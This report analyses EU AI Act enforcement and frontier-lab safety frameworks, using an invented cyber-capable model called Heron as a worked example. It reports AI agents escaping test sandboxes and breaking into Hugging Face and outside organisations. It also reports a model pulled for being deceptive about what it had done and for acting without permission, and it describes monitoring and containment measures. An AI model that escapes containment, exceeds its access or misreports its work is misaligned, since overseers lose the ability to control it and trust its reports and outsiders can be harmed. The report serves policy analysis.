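Suppose a developer is preparing to release Heron, a model that is good at cyberattacks, on Tuesday 6 October 2026. Heron and all the results, tiers and margins below are invented. The deadlines come from the chapter, counting Monday to Friday as business days.

The developer tells the Commission on 1 June that Heron will count as a model with systemic risk. At that point, the developer's Framework has one cyber tier, C1. A model reaches C1 if it can break into a simulated small company's network without human help in at least 20% of attempts. For C1, the developer plans to monitor vetted users and refuse cyber requests from anyone else. As a safety margin, it treats a tier as reached at half the stated rate, which is 10% for C1.

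In August, Heron succeeds in 55% of attempts. It has clearly reached C1, so the developer needs the C1 safeguards and a new tier that Heron has not reached. The developer builds a harder test, a simulated network with the defences of a power company. Heron succeeds in 6% of attempts when the developer's own team runs the test, and in 9% when outside evaluators with better tools run it. The developer then defines C2 as a 20% success rate on this test. Its safety margin lowers the limit to 10%, so Heron passes.

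| Date in 2026 | What happens | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | The developer notifies the Commission | Article 52(1) of the AI Act |
| 29 June | Last day for the developer to confirm its Framework, four weeks after the notification | Measure 1.1 |
| 6 July | Last day to give the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Measure 1.4 |
| 27 July to 21 August | Public call for outside evaluators | Appendix 3.5 |
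| 24 August to 18 September | Outside evaluators test Heron | Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 |
| 22 September | The developer confirms an updated Framework with tier C2 | Measure 1.3 |
| 29 September | Last day to give the AI Office the update | Measure 1.4 |
| 6 October | Release; Model Report due, or an interim version | Measure 7.7 |
| 27 October | Full Model Report due if the developer delayed it by the maximum 15 business days | Measure 7.7 |

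The chapter also requires a signatory to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release, which in this example means by 22 September. The four-week deadline falls much earlier here, so the two-week deadline would matter only for a developer that notified the Commission after 25 August. Measure 1.3 sets no minimum time between updating the Framework and releasing a model. The developer in the example updated its Framework two weeks before release, but it could have added C2 on 5 October and told the AI Office after the launch.

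The developer also set the C2 threshold after seeing the test results. Measure 4.1 does not prohibit this, but the developer has to justify the tier and record the change. An inspector who read only the final Framework would see a model comfortably below a 20% threshold, and would need the changelog to learn that the developer set the threshold after the tests.

A more cautious developer might set a stricter margin. With 9 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Heron's true success rate runs from about 5% to 16%. If the developer required the top of that interval to be below 10%, Heron would fail. Measure 4.2 would then prevent the release until the developer had added safeguards or obtained better evidence. Both developers could say that they had used a safety margin and taken uncertainty into account.

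By the morning of 6 October, the AI Office should have had the Framework, including C2, for at least a week, but it may not have the Model Report. The chapter requires access to the report only "by the time" the model goes on the market, so a developer that sends it at nine o'clock and releases Heron at noon has met the deadline. Officials would have three hours to read the justification, the test results and the evaluators' report, and the release would not depend on whether they had finished.

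Measure 7.7 lets the developer send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and if it provides an interim report "without delay". The interim report needs only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5: the justification for releasing the model, the conditions under which that justification would fail, an account of the decision, and any news that would change the wider picture of systemic risk, such as a new training technique. The detailed test results, the samples, the description of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' report can wait for the full report.

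In that case the AI Office would start with an argument and little of the evidence for it. The interim report might mention the evaluators' 9%, but officials could not yet check how the evaluators got that figure. If officials found a serious flaw on 27 October, people would already have been using Heron for three weeks. If the developer had published the weights, it would be too late to withdraw the model. Before this delay, the AI Office has to judge only whether the developer is acting in good faith, not whether the model is safe.

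Suppose the developer releases a cheaper version, Heron Lite, in December, when the AI Office already has Heron's full report. If Heron Lite scores no higher than Heron on the relevant benchmarks and the other conditions hold, no outsider has to test it. The developer writes a new Model Report that relies on the comparison with Heron. Both models use the same C2 tier, so if the developer set that tier at the wrong level, the mistake also affects Heron Lite.

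### What changed between the drafts

The Commission published the second draft of the Code on 19 December 2024, according to its announcement of the third draft. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version has stricter rules than the second draft on when a company must stop and when it needs outside evaluators, but looser rules on most other things.

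| Subject | Second draft | Final chapter | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance criteria | Every risk has a tier at which it is unacceptable, on a scale that is comparable between companies where possible | Each company defines measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Looser |
| Decision to proceed | The Framework describes the conditions under which the company will not proceed | The company proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable | Tighter |
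| Outside evaluation | Required where the company can't show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on sale, or lacks the expertise itself | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Tighter on when, narrower on what |
| Model Report | Due by release, with companies encouraged to send it two weeks earlier | Due by release, or up to 15 business days later | Looser |
| Publication | The Framework and Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Looser |

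For each risk, the second draft required a company to choose at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, perhaps only without safeguards, and to explain the choice. The tiers also had to align with best practice and follow any AI Office guidance, including on where to set the unacceptable level. If companies had followed these rules closely, an official could have compared one company's unacceptable tier for cyber risk with another's.

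Lexis+, a legal information service, reports that the third draft asked companies to define the criteria themselves and to separate acceptable from unacceptable tiers. The final chapter does not require a tier marked unacceptable and has no comparable scale. It requires tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities, whereas the second draft also allowed tiers based only on harmful scenarios or expected use. This makes it easier to check whether a model has reached a tier, but not whether the tier is set at a sensible level.

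The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the second draft's numerical performance indicators. One had proposed, for example, that 80% of the tests for the highest risk tier should be state of the art and that outsiders or the company should have reproduced half of them. The drafters said not to expect these indicators in the final version. The second draft had also required "a clear chain of reasoning" between the evidence and the company's safety claims, which the final text replaced with a detailed justification. The earlier wording was closer to a safety case, because it asked a company to show how each part of the evidence supported its conclusion.

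The third draft went furthest on outside evaluation. Commitment II.11 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required a company to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk before release, including tests of the model, unless it could deem the model sufficiently safe. The final version requires only the tests. Outsiders who assess risk can question the company's reasoning, so this change narrows their role to reporting how the model performed.

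The exemption from outside evaluation also changed. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an example Framework based mainly on the final chapter, with a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". In METR's version based on the third draft, the heading was "safely derived models". The exemption seems to have originally been for models built from one that was already safe. Under the final text, a company can compare two models that have nothing in common except their scores and expected risks.

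The reporting dates changed partly because companies feared a permissioning regime. In the second draft, the drafters explained that companies worried that sending a Model Report to the AI Office might imply a need for approval before release, so they had clarified that the report was due at release and not before. Companies also feared that mandatory outside assessment would lead to approval in practice, and the drafters replied that companies were free to disagree with the assessors. Although the second draft did not require approval, the final chapter went further to address these fears by dropping the encouragement to send the report two weeks early and adding the 15-day delay.

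### Should companies set their own tiers?

The drafters' published explanations defend flexibility in general more than they defend letting companies write their own tiers. In the second draft, they argued for an "outcome-based approach" to safeguards because a fixed list could become outdated or even counterproductive. They also wanted to avoid a rigid process for analysing risk. The same reasoning applies fairly well to tiers. If the Commission had tied a cyber tier to a particular test in July 2025, the tier would have become useless once every new model passed the test or developers learned to train for it. Companies also know more about their models than the AI Office does, and the science is too immature for anyone to be sure where a dangerous level begins.

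This is a good argument for letting companies choose their tests, but a weaker one for letting them choose how much risk is acceptable. British nuclear and offshore operators also choose their own methods, but they did not write the standard they have to meet. The second draft also shows that a compromise was possible. Under that draft, companies would have written their own tiers but followed the AI Office's guidance on the unacceptable level. In their statement on the final version, the drafters mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without connecting them to the tiers.

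A recital requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The drafters urged the AI Office to provide such guidance continually and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The AI Office could therefore publish its own view of where a cyber tier should be set without waiting for a new Code, although that view would be harder to enforce than a tier in the Code's text.

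Critics mainly wanted more outside checking. The drafters reported that some commenters on the first draft still pressed for mandatory external testing before release. In a survey of experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. The survey predates the final chapter, so it measures support for independent audits in general, not for the version the Commission adopted.

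Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, responded to the third draft by comparing general-purpose models to car engines, which governments regulate through safety standards for the engine itself. She said that the Code should reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them. Her comparison is also an argument against letting developers write their own tiers, because engine makers have to meet standards set by others.

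More outside testing would not settle this disagreement. Evaluators could confirm that Heron breaks into the power company's network in 9 attempts out of 100, and might find tools that raise the figure to 15, but they would have no say in whether C2 should start at 20% or at 5%.

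## Can the European Commission stop a model whose justification is weak?

The European Commission can tell a company to take a model off the EU market, but a company does not need the Commission's approval to release one there. A company can therefore release a model with a weak justification unless officials notice the weakness in time and have legal grounds to act.

### What the law requires of every provider

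The legal duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, not from the Code. A company that provides a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

Article 55 sets no acceptable level of risk. The Commission could challenge outdated tests fairly easily, because the article requires tests to reflect the state of the art. If a company runs good tests but argues badly from them, the Commission would find it harder to show that the company has broken the law.

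These duties apply to models as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) is this capable, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing that line, or of learning that it will. The company can argue in the notification that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. A company that makes this argument has to persuade an official, as an offshore operator does, but the official decides only whether the duties apply to the model.

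Under Article 56, the AI Office can invite companies to sign the Code of Practice but cannot compel them. The Code provides that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could in theory carry out every measure and still break the Act. Failing to carry out a measure does not automatically break the Act either.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and Meta did not sign the code.

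A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". On paper, this is closer to a safety case than the signatories' duty, because the company has no agreed list of measures to point to and must explain why its own methods are good enough. But the Act does not make the company wait for the Commission's assessment, so it can release the model before defending its methods.

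Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. This deadline applies to all three models that the Code's drafters gave as examples in July 2025, including OpenAI's o3. For newer models, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

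### The Commission's powers

In an answer on its AI Act help site, the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

| Power | Trigger | What the Commission must establish | Usable before release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request information (Article 91) | Officials need documents or answers to check compliance | That the information is necessary for the check | Probably, once the company has notified the model |
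| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Replies to information requests are insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | No finding of danger, but the AI Office must first consult the AI Board of member states | Disputed |
| Request safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation under Article 92 | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level | Disputed, because it needs an evaluation |
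| Request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | None stated | That the step is "necessary and appropriate" | Perhaps for a restriction; withdrawal and recall come after release |
| Order interim measures (Implementing Regulation 2026/1755) | Urgent risk of serious damage | An infringement, on a first look at the evidence | Apparently |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | An infringement, or a refusal to give information, give access or carry out a requested measure | Intent or negligence | Only for duties that already apply |

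Under Article 91, a company "shall supply" the information the Commission requests, and each request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Officials can use this power without suspecting wrongdoing. They also have a reason to formally request documents they already have, because Article 101 penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to a formal request, and a Model Report that a signatory sends under the Code is not such a reply.

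An evaluation goes further, because officials test the model themselves. Article 92 allows an evaluation when the replies to information requests are not enough to judge compliance. It also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Officials don't have to request information before an evaluation of systemic risk.

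Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model if it considers this necessary and appropriate, without first finishing an evaluation. It can request safeguards, a milder measure, only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. EU courts would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

Article 93 also has a gap. It lets the Commission ask a company to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, but not with Article 55, which requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If officials find a company's risk assessment unconvincing, they can't simply use Article 93 to request a better one. They can ask further questions, evaluate the model themselves, seek a restriction on its sale, or start working towards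 a fine.

The Commission can also negotiate. If a company offers during a formal dialogue to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A company could, for example, promise to keep certain cyber capabilities from the public until outside testers have approved its safeguards. That promise would bind the company in a way the Code does not, but the company would have to offer it first.

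Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. In setting the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company has made under the Code. The company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the Court can also increase it.

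### Access, experts and interim measures

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets out how the Commission uses these powers, took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can ask for access to its weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could learn which tests the Commission uses and train its next model to pass them.

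The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. The company being evaluated can object in writing to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. Under the Code, the company finds its own evaluators.

Article 5(3) of the regulation comes closest to a power to stop a release. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on a first look, so it can act before completing an investigation.

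The Commission's power to stop a model has two weaknesses. The phrase "made available" covers every supply of a model in the EU, not only the first, so a company could argue that the Commission may halt further sales of a released model but may not block a launch. The power also applies "before opening proceedings", so it is unclear whether the Commission can still use it after a formal case has begun.

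The legal basis is a bigger problem. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures. The Commission created the power to order them in a regulation that it based mainly on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that could lead to a fine. A company could ask the Court of Justice to rule that a power to block a product goes beyond detailed rules. The Commission has a similar power in EU competition law, but there the EU's legislators put it in the main regulation.

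### What officials could do about Heron

The example of Heron, the invented cyber-capable model from the previous section, shows how long these steps take. Suppose officials read the developer's updated Framework on 29 September and notice in the changelog that the developer set its C2 threshold after seeing the test results. On 30 September, they send an information request for the outside evaluators' report, with a two-week deadline. The developer releases Heron on 6 October as planned, since nothing in Article 91 suspends a release while a request is pending.

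The report arrives on 14 October. It gives the 9% success rate on the harder test, and Commission officials think a safe limit would have been 5%. They need an evaluation before they can request safeguards, so they consult the AI Board, appoint experts and obtain access. If the experts get the success rate up to 15%, the developer will reply that this is still below its 20% threshold. But the Commission does not have to use that threshold at this stage. It has to show serious and substantiated concern, and it can decide for itself whether 15% justifies that. By then, people may have been using Heron for months.

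The Commission could have blocked the launch with interim measures only if there had been an apparent infringement of the Act. The Code does not prohibit setting a threshold after the tests, and Article 55 does not mention thresholds, so a weak justification would probably not have been enough. If the developer had run no cyber tests, the infringement would have been easy to show. Interim measures are therefore much better suited to a missing justification than to a weak one.

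The Commission could also try to evaluate Heron before the launch. The developer notified the Commission four months ahead, on 1 June, and Article 92 does not require a model to be on the market. However, the developer could refuse access by arguing that a model still in testing is not yet a "general-purpose AI model" under the Act. If the Commission won that argument, the evaluation would give officials evidence, but the developer could still release Heron before the evaluation was finished.

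The Commission cannot stop a model on doubts alone, so it is in much the same position as the COMAH authority for British chemical plants.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the week of 24 August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models but not to all, because the Commission had already been talking closely with some of them. She did not name the recipients. The Commission asked:

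- how they prevent people, or an AI system, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv, a second request is the step before a fine for not replying, but neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires a second request.

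On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Five days later, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had judged the documents both had volunteered to be insufficient. That finding does not by itself permit an evaluation to check compliance, because Article 92 requires the replies to formal requests to be insufficient.

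On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explains that the companies had reported incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how many took place in Europe, and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

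The Commission may soon go further. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission must open formal proceedings to fine a company, and these are slow. It has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. It can fine a company for conduct up to five years old, and each information request restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. These time limits help officials punish past infringements but do little to stop a dangerous release.

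As far as the published accounts show, the Commission has not asked any company to defend its decision that a particular model was safe enough to release. It has asked about security, outside testing, monitoring and incidents. Nobody yet knows what the Commission would count as an inadequate justification.

Ordering a company to withdraw a model would also be a political decision. Most companies with the most advanced models are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". More than four months in, the Commission has used only the mildest of its formal powers.

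### Do the rules cover a model that is still in testing?

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during its tests. If the tested models were not yet on the EU market, it is unclear whether the companies owed the EU any duty to prevent these breaches.

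Lawyers cited by Constantin think the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's powers, and the text gives them good grounds. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the scope of the whole Act, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. On this reading, an unreleased model is not a general-purpose AI model, so it cannot be one with systemic risk, and Article 55 does not apply to it.

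Other parts of the Act support a wider reading. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if the duties covered nothing before release. Recital 114 describes measures along "the entire model's lifecycle". According to the Commission's FAQ, if the Commission rejects a company's claim that its model poses no systemic risk, the duties apply from when the model meets the compute threshold, which normally happens during training. But the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines on these rules are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

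A reading between these two may be easier to defend. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), exempts models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", but adds that a company must still comply once it places the model on the market. On this reading, the company would have no obligations while testing the model, but on release it would have to show that it had assessed and mitigated the risks from development. A break-in during testing would then be evidence against its justification. The Commission would have a case against a company that went on to release the model, but not against one that kept it in the laboratory.

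Some tests fall outside the exemption. It covers only work done before release, so a company testing a model already on sale in the EU could not rely on it. Article 2(8) also does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Agents that break into a real company are acting in the real world, but they may not meet this definition, because OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents contained.

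The Commission can apply the Act more easily to a company's everyday use of its own model than to a test. The European Commission's FAQ counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to write much of the code for its public chatbot. Purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights are exempt, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Location could still matter, since the Act's definitions concern supply and use in the EU. If only engineers in California use a model, the Commission would have to show some connection to Europe.

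Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission might build a case on that basis, but the Hugging Face break-in happened before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. It could avoid that problem by examining whether the companies' assessments were still inadequate after that date.

The dispute affects safety cases because some of the dangers they address can arise before release. An agent that escapes from a test can harm outsiders even if the developer never sells the model. Britain's nuclear hold points deal with the same problem, but under the lawyers' reading, the EU has nothing similar. A developer could then train and test increasingly dangerous models for years without having to justify any of them, as long as it did not release them or use them in Europe.

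## What happens when developers set their own acceptance criteria?

EU law leaves the decision to release a model with the company, which decides under its own framework. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework that names dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do when a model acquires them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not specify how good the safeguards must then be, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to wait until its safeguards are ready. All three companies can rewrite their frameworks without outside approval, and have done so.

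### What each framework requires before release

Google DeepMind comes closest to making a safety case a condition of deployment. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. When a model reaches one, the company develops and tests safeguards and writes a safety case. It will release the model externally "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

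The framework does not identify that function. The 2025 version named three councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response to a warning sign, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes the update's new, lower capability levels but calls its governance section thin.

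Google DeepMind judges whether risk is acceptable by asking whether its safeguards are proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and sets no numerical limit. This resembles the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, but it lacks the rule on grossly disproportionate costs and has no inspector who can disagree.

Google DeepMind can also justify a release on the grounds that another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, so one more adds little risk. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a cyberattack and always choose the least protected one. A rival's safeguards stop 60% of them, and Google DeepMind's would stop 70%. Releasing Google DeepMind's model changes almost nothing at first. If the rival later improves to 95%, the attackers switch to Google DeepMind's model and about 300 a year succeed, compared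 with 50 if both companies had reached 95%. The framework allows Google DeepMind to revise its assessment after release, but does not require it to do so when a rival improves.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

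The two reports together serve much of the purpose of a safety case, but without a clear pass mark. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

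Anthropic used to have the strictest rule of the three. Its current policy relies on Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026), the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, but neither power lets it block a release.

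| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition for release | No general promise to wait for safeguards | Remaining risk is "acceptable" | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Safety case | Risk Reports covering all deployed models | Required at a Critical Capability Level | Reports on capabilities and safeguards; safety cases introduced by November 2026 |
| Who accepts it | The company, with outside review if the trust requests it | An unnamed internal body | Leadership, advised by an internal group |
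| Effect of rivals | Reason for dropping the pledge to pause | Weaker safeguards elsewhere can make a release acceptable | A rival's similar model can justify releasing a critical-risk one |

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with safeguards the company had to have in place before building or releasing more dangerous models. Anthropic accepted that it would have to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

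Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's pledge to pause scaling or delay releases if a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures, a change the company confirmed, according to Firstpost. In April, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, a freedom it would have had without the statement.

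Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, sets out the argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic would fall behind and the leading developers might be less careful. Anthropic therefore turned Security Level 4, its most demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft, into a recommendation for the whole industry. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

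A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic could have made its pledge conditional on rivals' actions from the start, so changing it from unconditional to conditional was "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting any company's safety promises.

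The argument from competition is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If several companies sell models that can help with a cyberattack, one company's pause may not stop many attackers. But if a model might escape its developer's control, a pause by that developer reduces the risk directly, whatever its rivals do. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists the safeguards on rival models as a factor in releases that carry a risk of misuse, but not in the matching test for misalignment. In both cases, the level of security around the weights may still depend on what others do.

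GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had. The change therefore matters most for a future model that needs protections the company has not yet built. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to wait for those protections, and now it can decide whether to wait. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors, so the policy may still require a pause in some circumstances.

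According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. It had no general duty to pause. Outsiders cannot tell whether any criterion required the pause, or what would have justified ending it early.

### Does OpenAI now require a safety case for training?

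In late September 2026, after an agent in training had slipped through its internet restrictions, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. They cover three areas, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- **alignment training:** checking the training data, not rewarding models for cheating, and tracking whether a model recognises that someone is testing it
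- **containment:** attacking the sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, with partly trained models to find gaps
- **monitoring:** detecting misaligned actions live, alerting a person on call and automatically pausing the run before it causes harm

OpenAI wrote that a run's documentation would "ideally" amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the complexity of new AI models made it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines therefore do not bar OpenAI from continuing a run without an adequate safety case. They recommend blocking thresholds, which would stop a run if a model became too good at recognising tests, but The Indian Express's account gives no values for them.

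The approval procedure is more definite. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist among those who must approve, and notes that the guidelines also allow for written dissents and pausing a run. All three work for the company that wants to train the model. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, and doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

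The guidelines also exclude deployment, whether inside or outside the company. A training run could therefore satisfy every guideline and still produce a model that is unsafe to release. A safety case for the release would need other evidence, such as how the model behaves with users who try to misuse it.

By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, announcing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI now requires the review but still decides what evidence is enough, and the word "may" leaves it unclear when a decision has to reach the committee.

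OpenAI's clearest stopping rule is narrower and applies when automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inconclusive result therefore means stopping, and affirmative safety would treat a whole model the same way. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

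### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions on two models in September 2026 are the best evidence on whether a company will follow its own criteria when doing so is against its interests.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. It then applied its strictest security rules to work on the model. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet those rules. OpenAI had also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was holding back its largest planned RL run.

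The Preparedness Framework probably contributed to this restraint. Since at least April 2025 it had required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra was one. But OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to its own agents breaking into Hugging Face in July, so the framework was not the only reason.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it that week but restricted access to its most powerful cyber functions.

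This release did not break the framework, which requires added safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold but does not forbid its release. A critical capability behind strong restrictions can be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can use. Whether Astra would have passed OpenAI's older "medium risk" limit depends on how much of the risk the company thought its restrictions removed, and no outsider had to agree with that estimate before the release.

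On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the passages thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions.

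The decision shows that internal tests can stop a finished model, even at a commercial cost. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days earlier, and thezvi thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position. However, several things made it easier to cancel this release than most:

- GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell.
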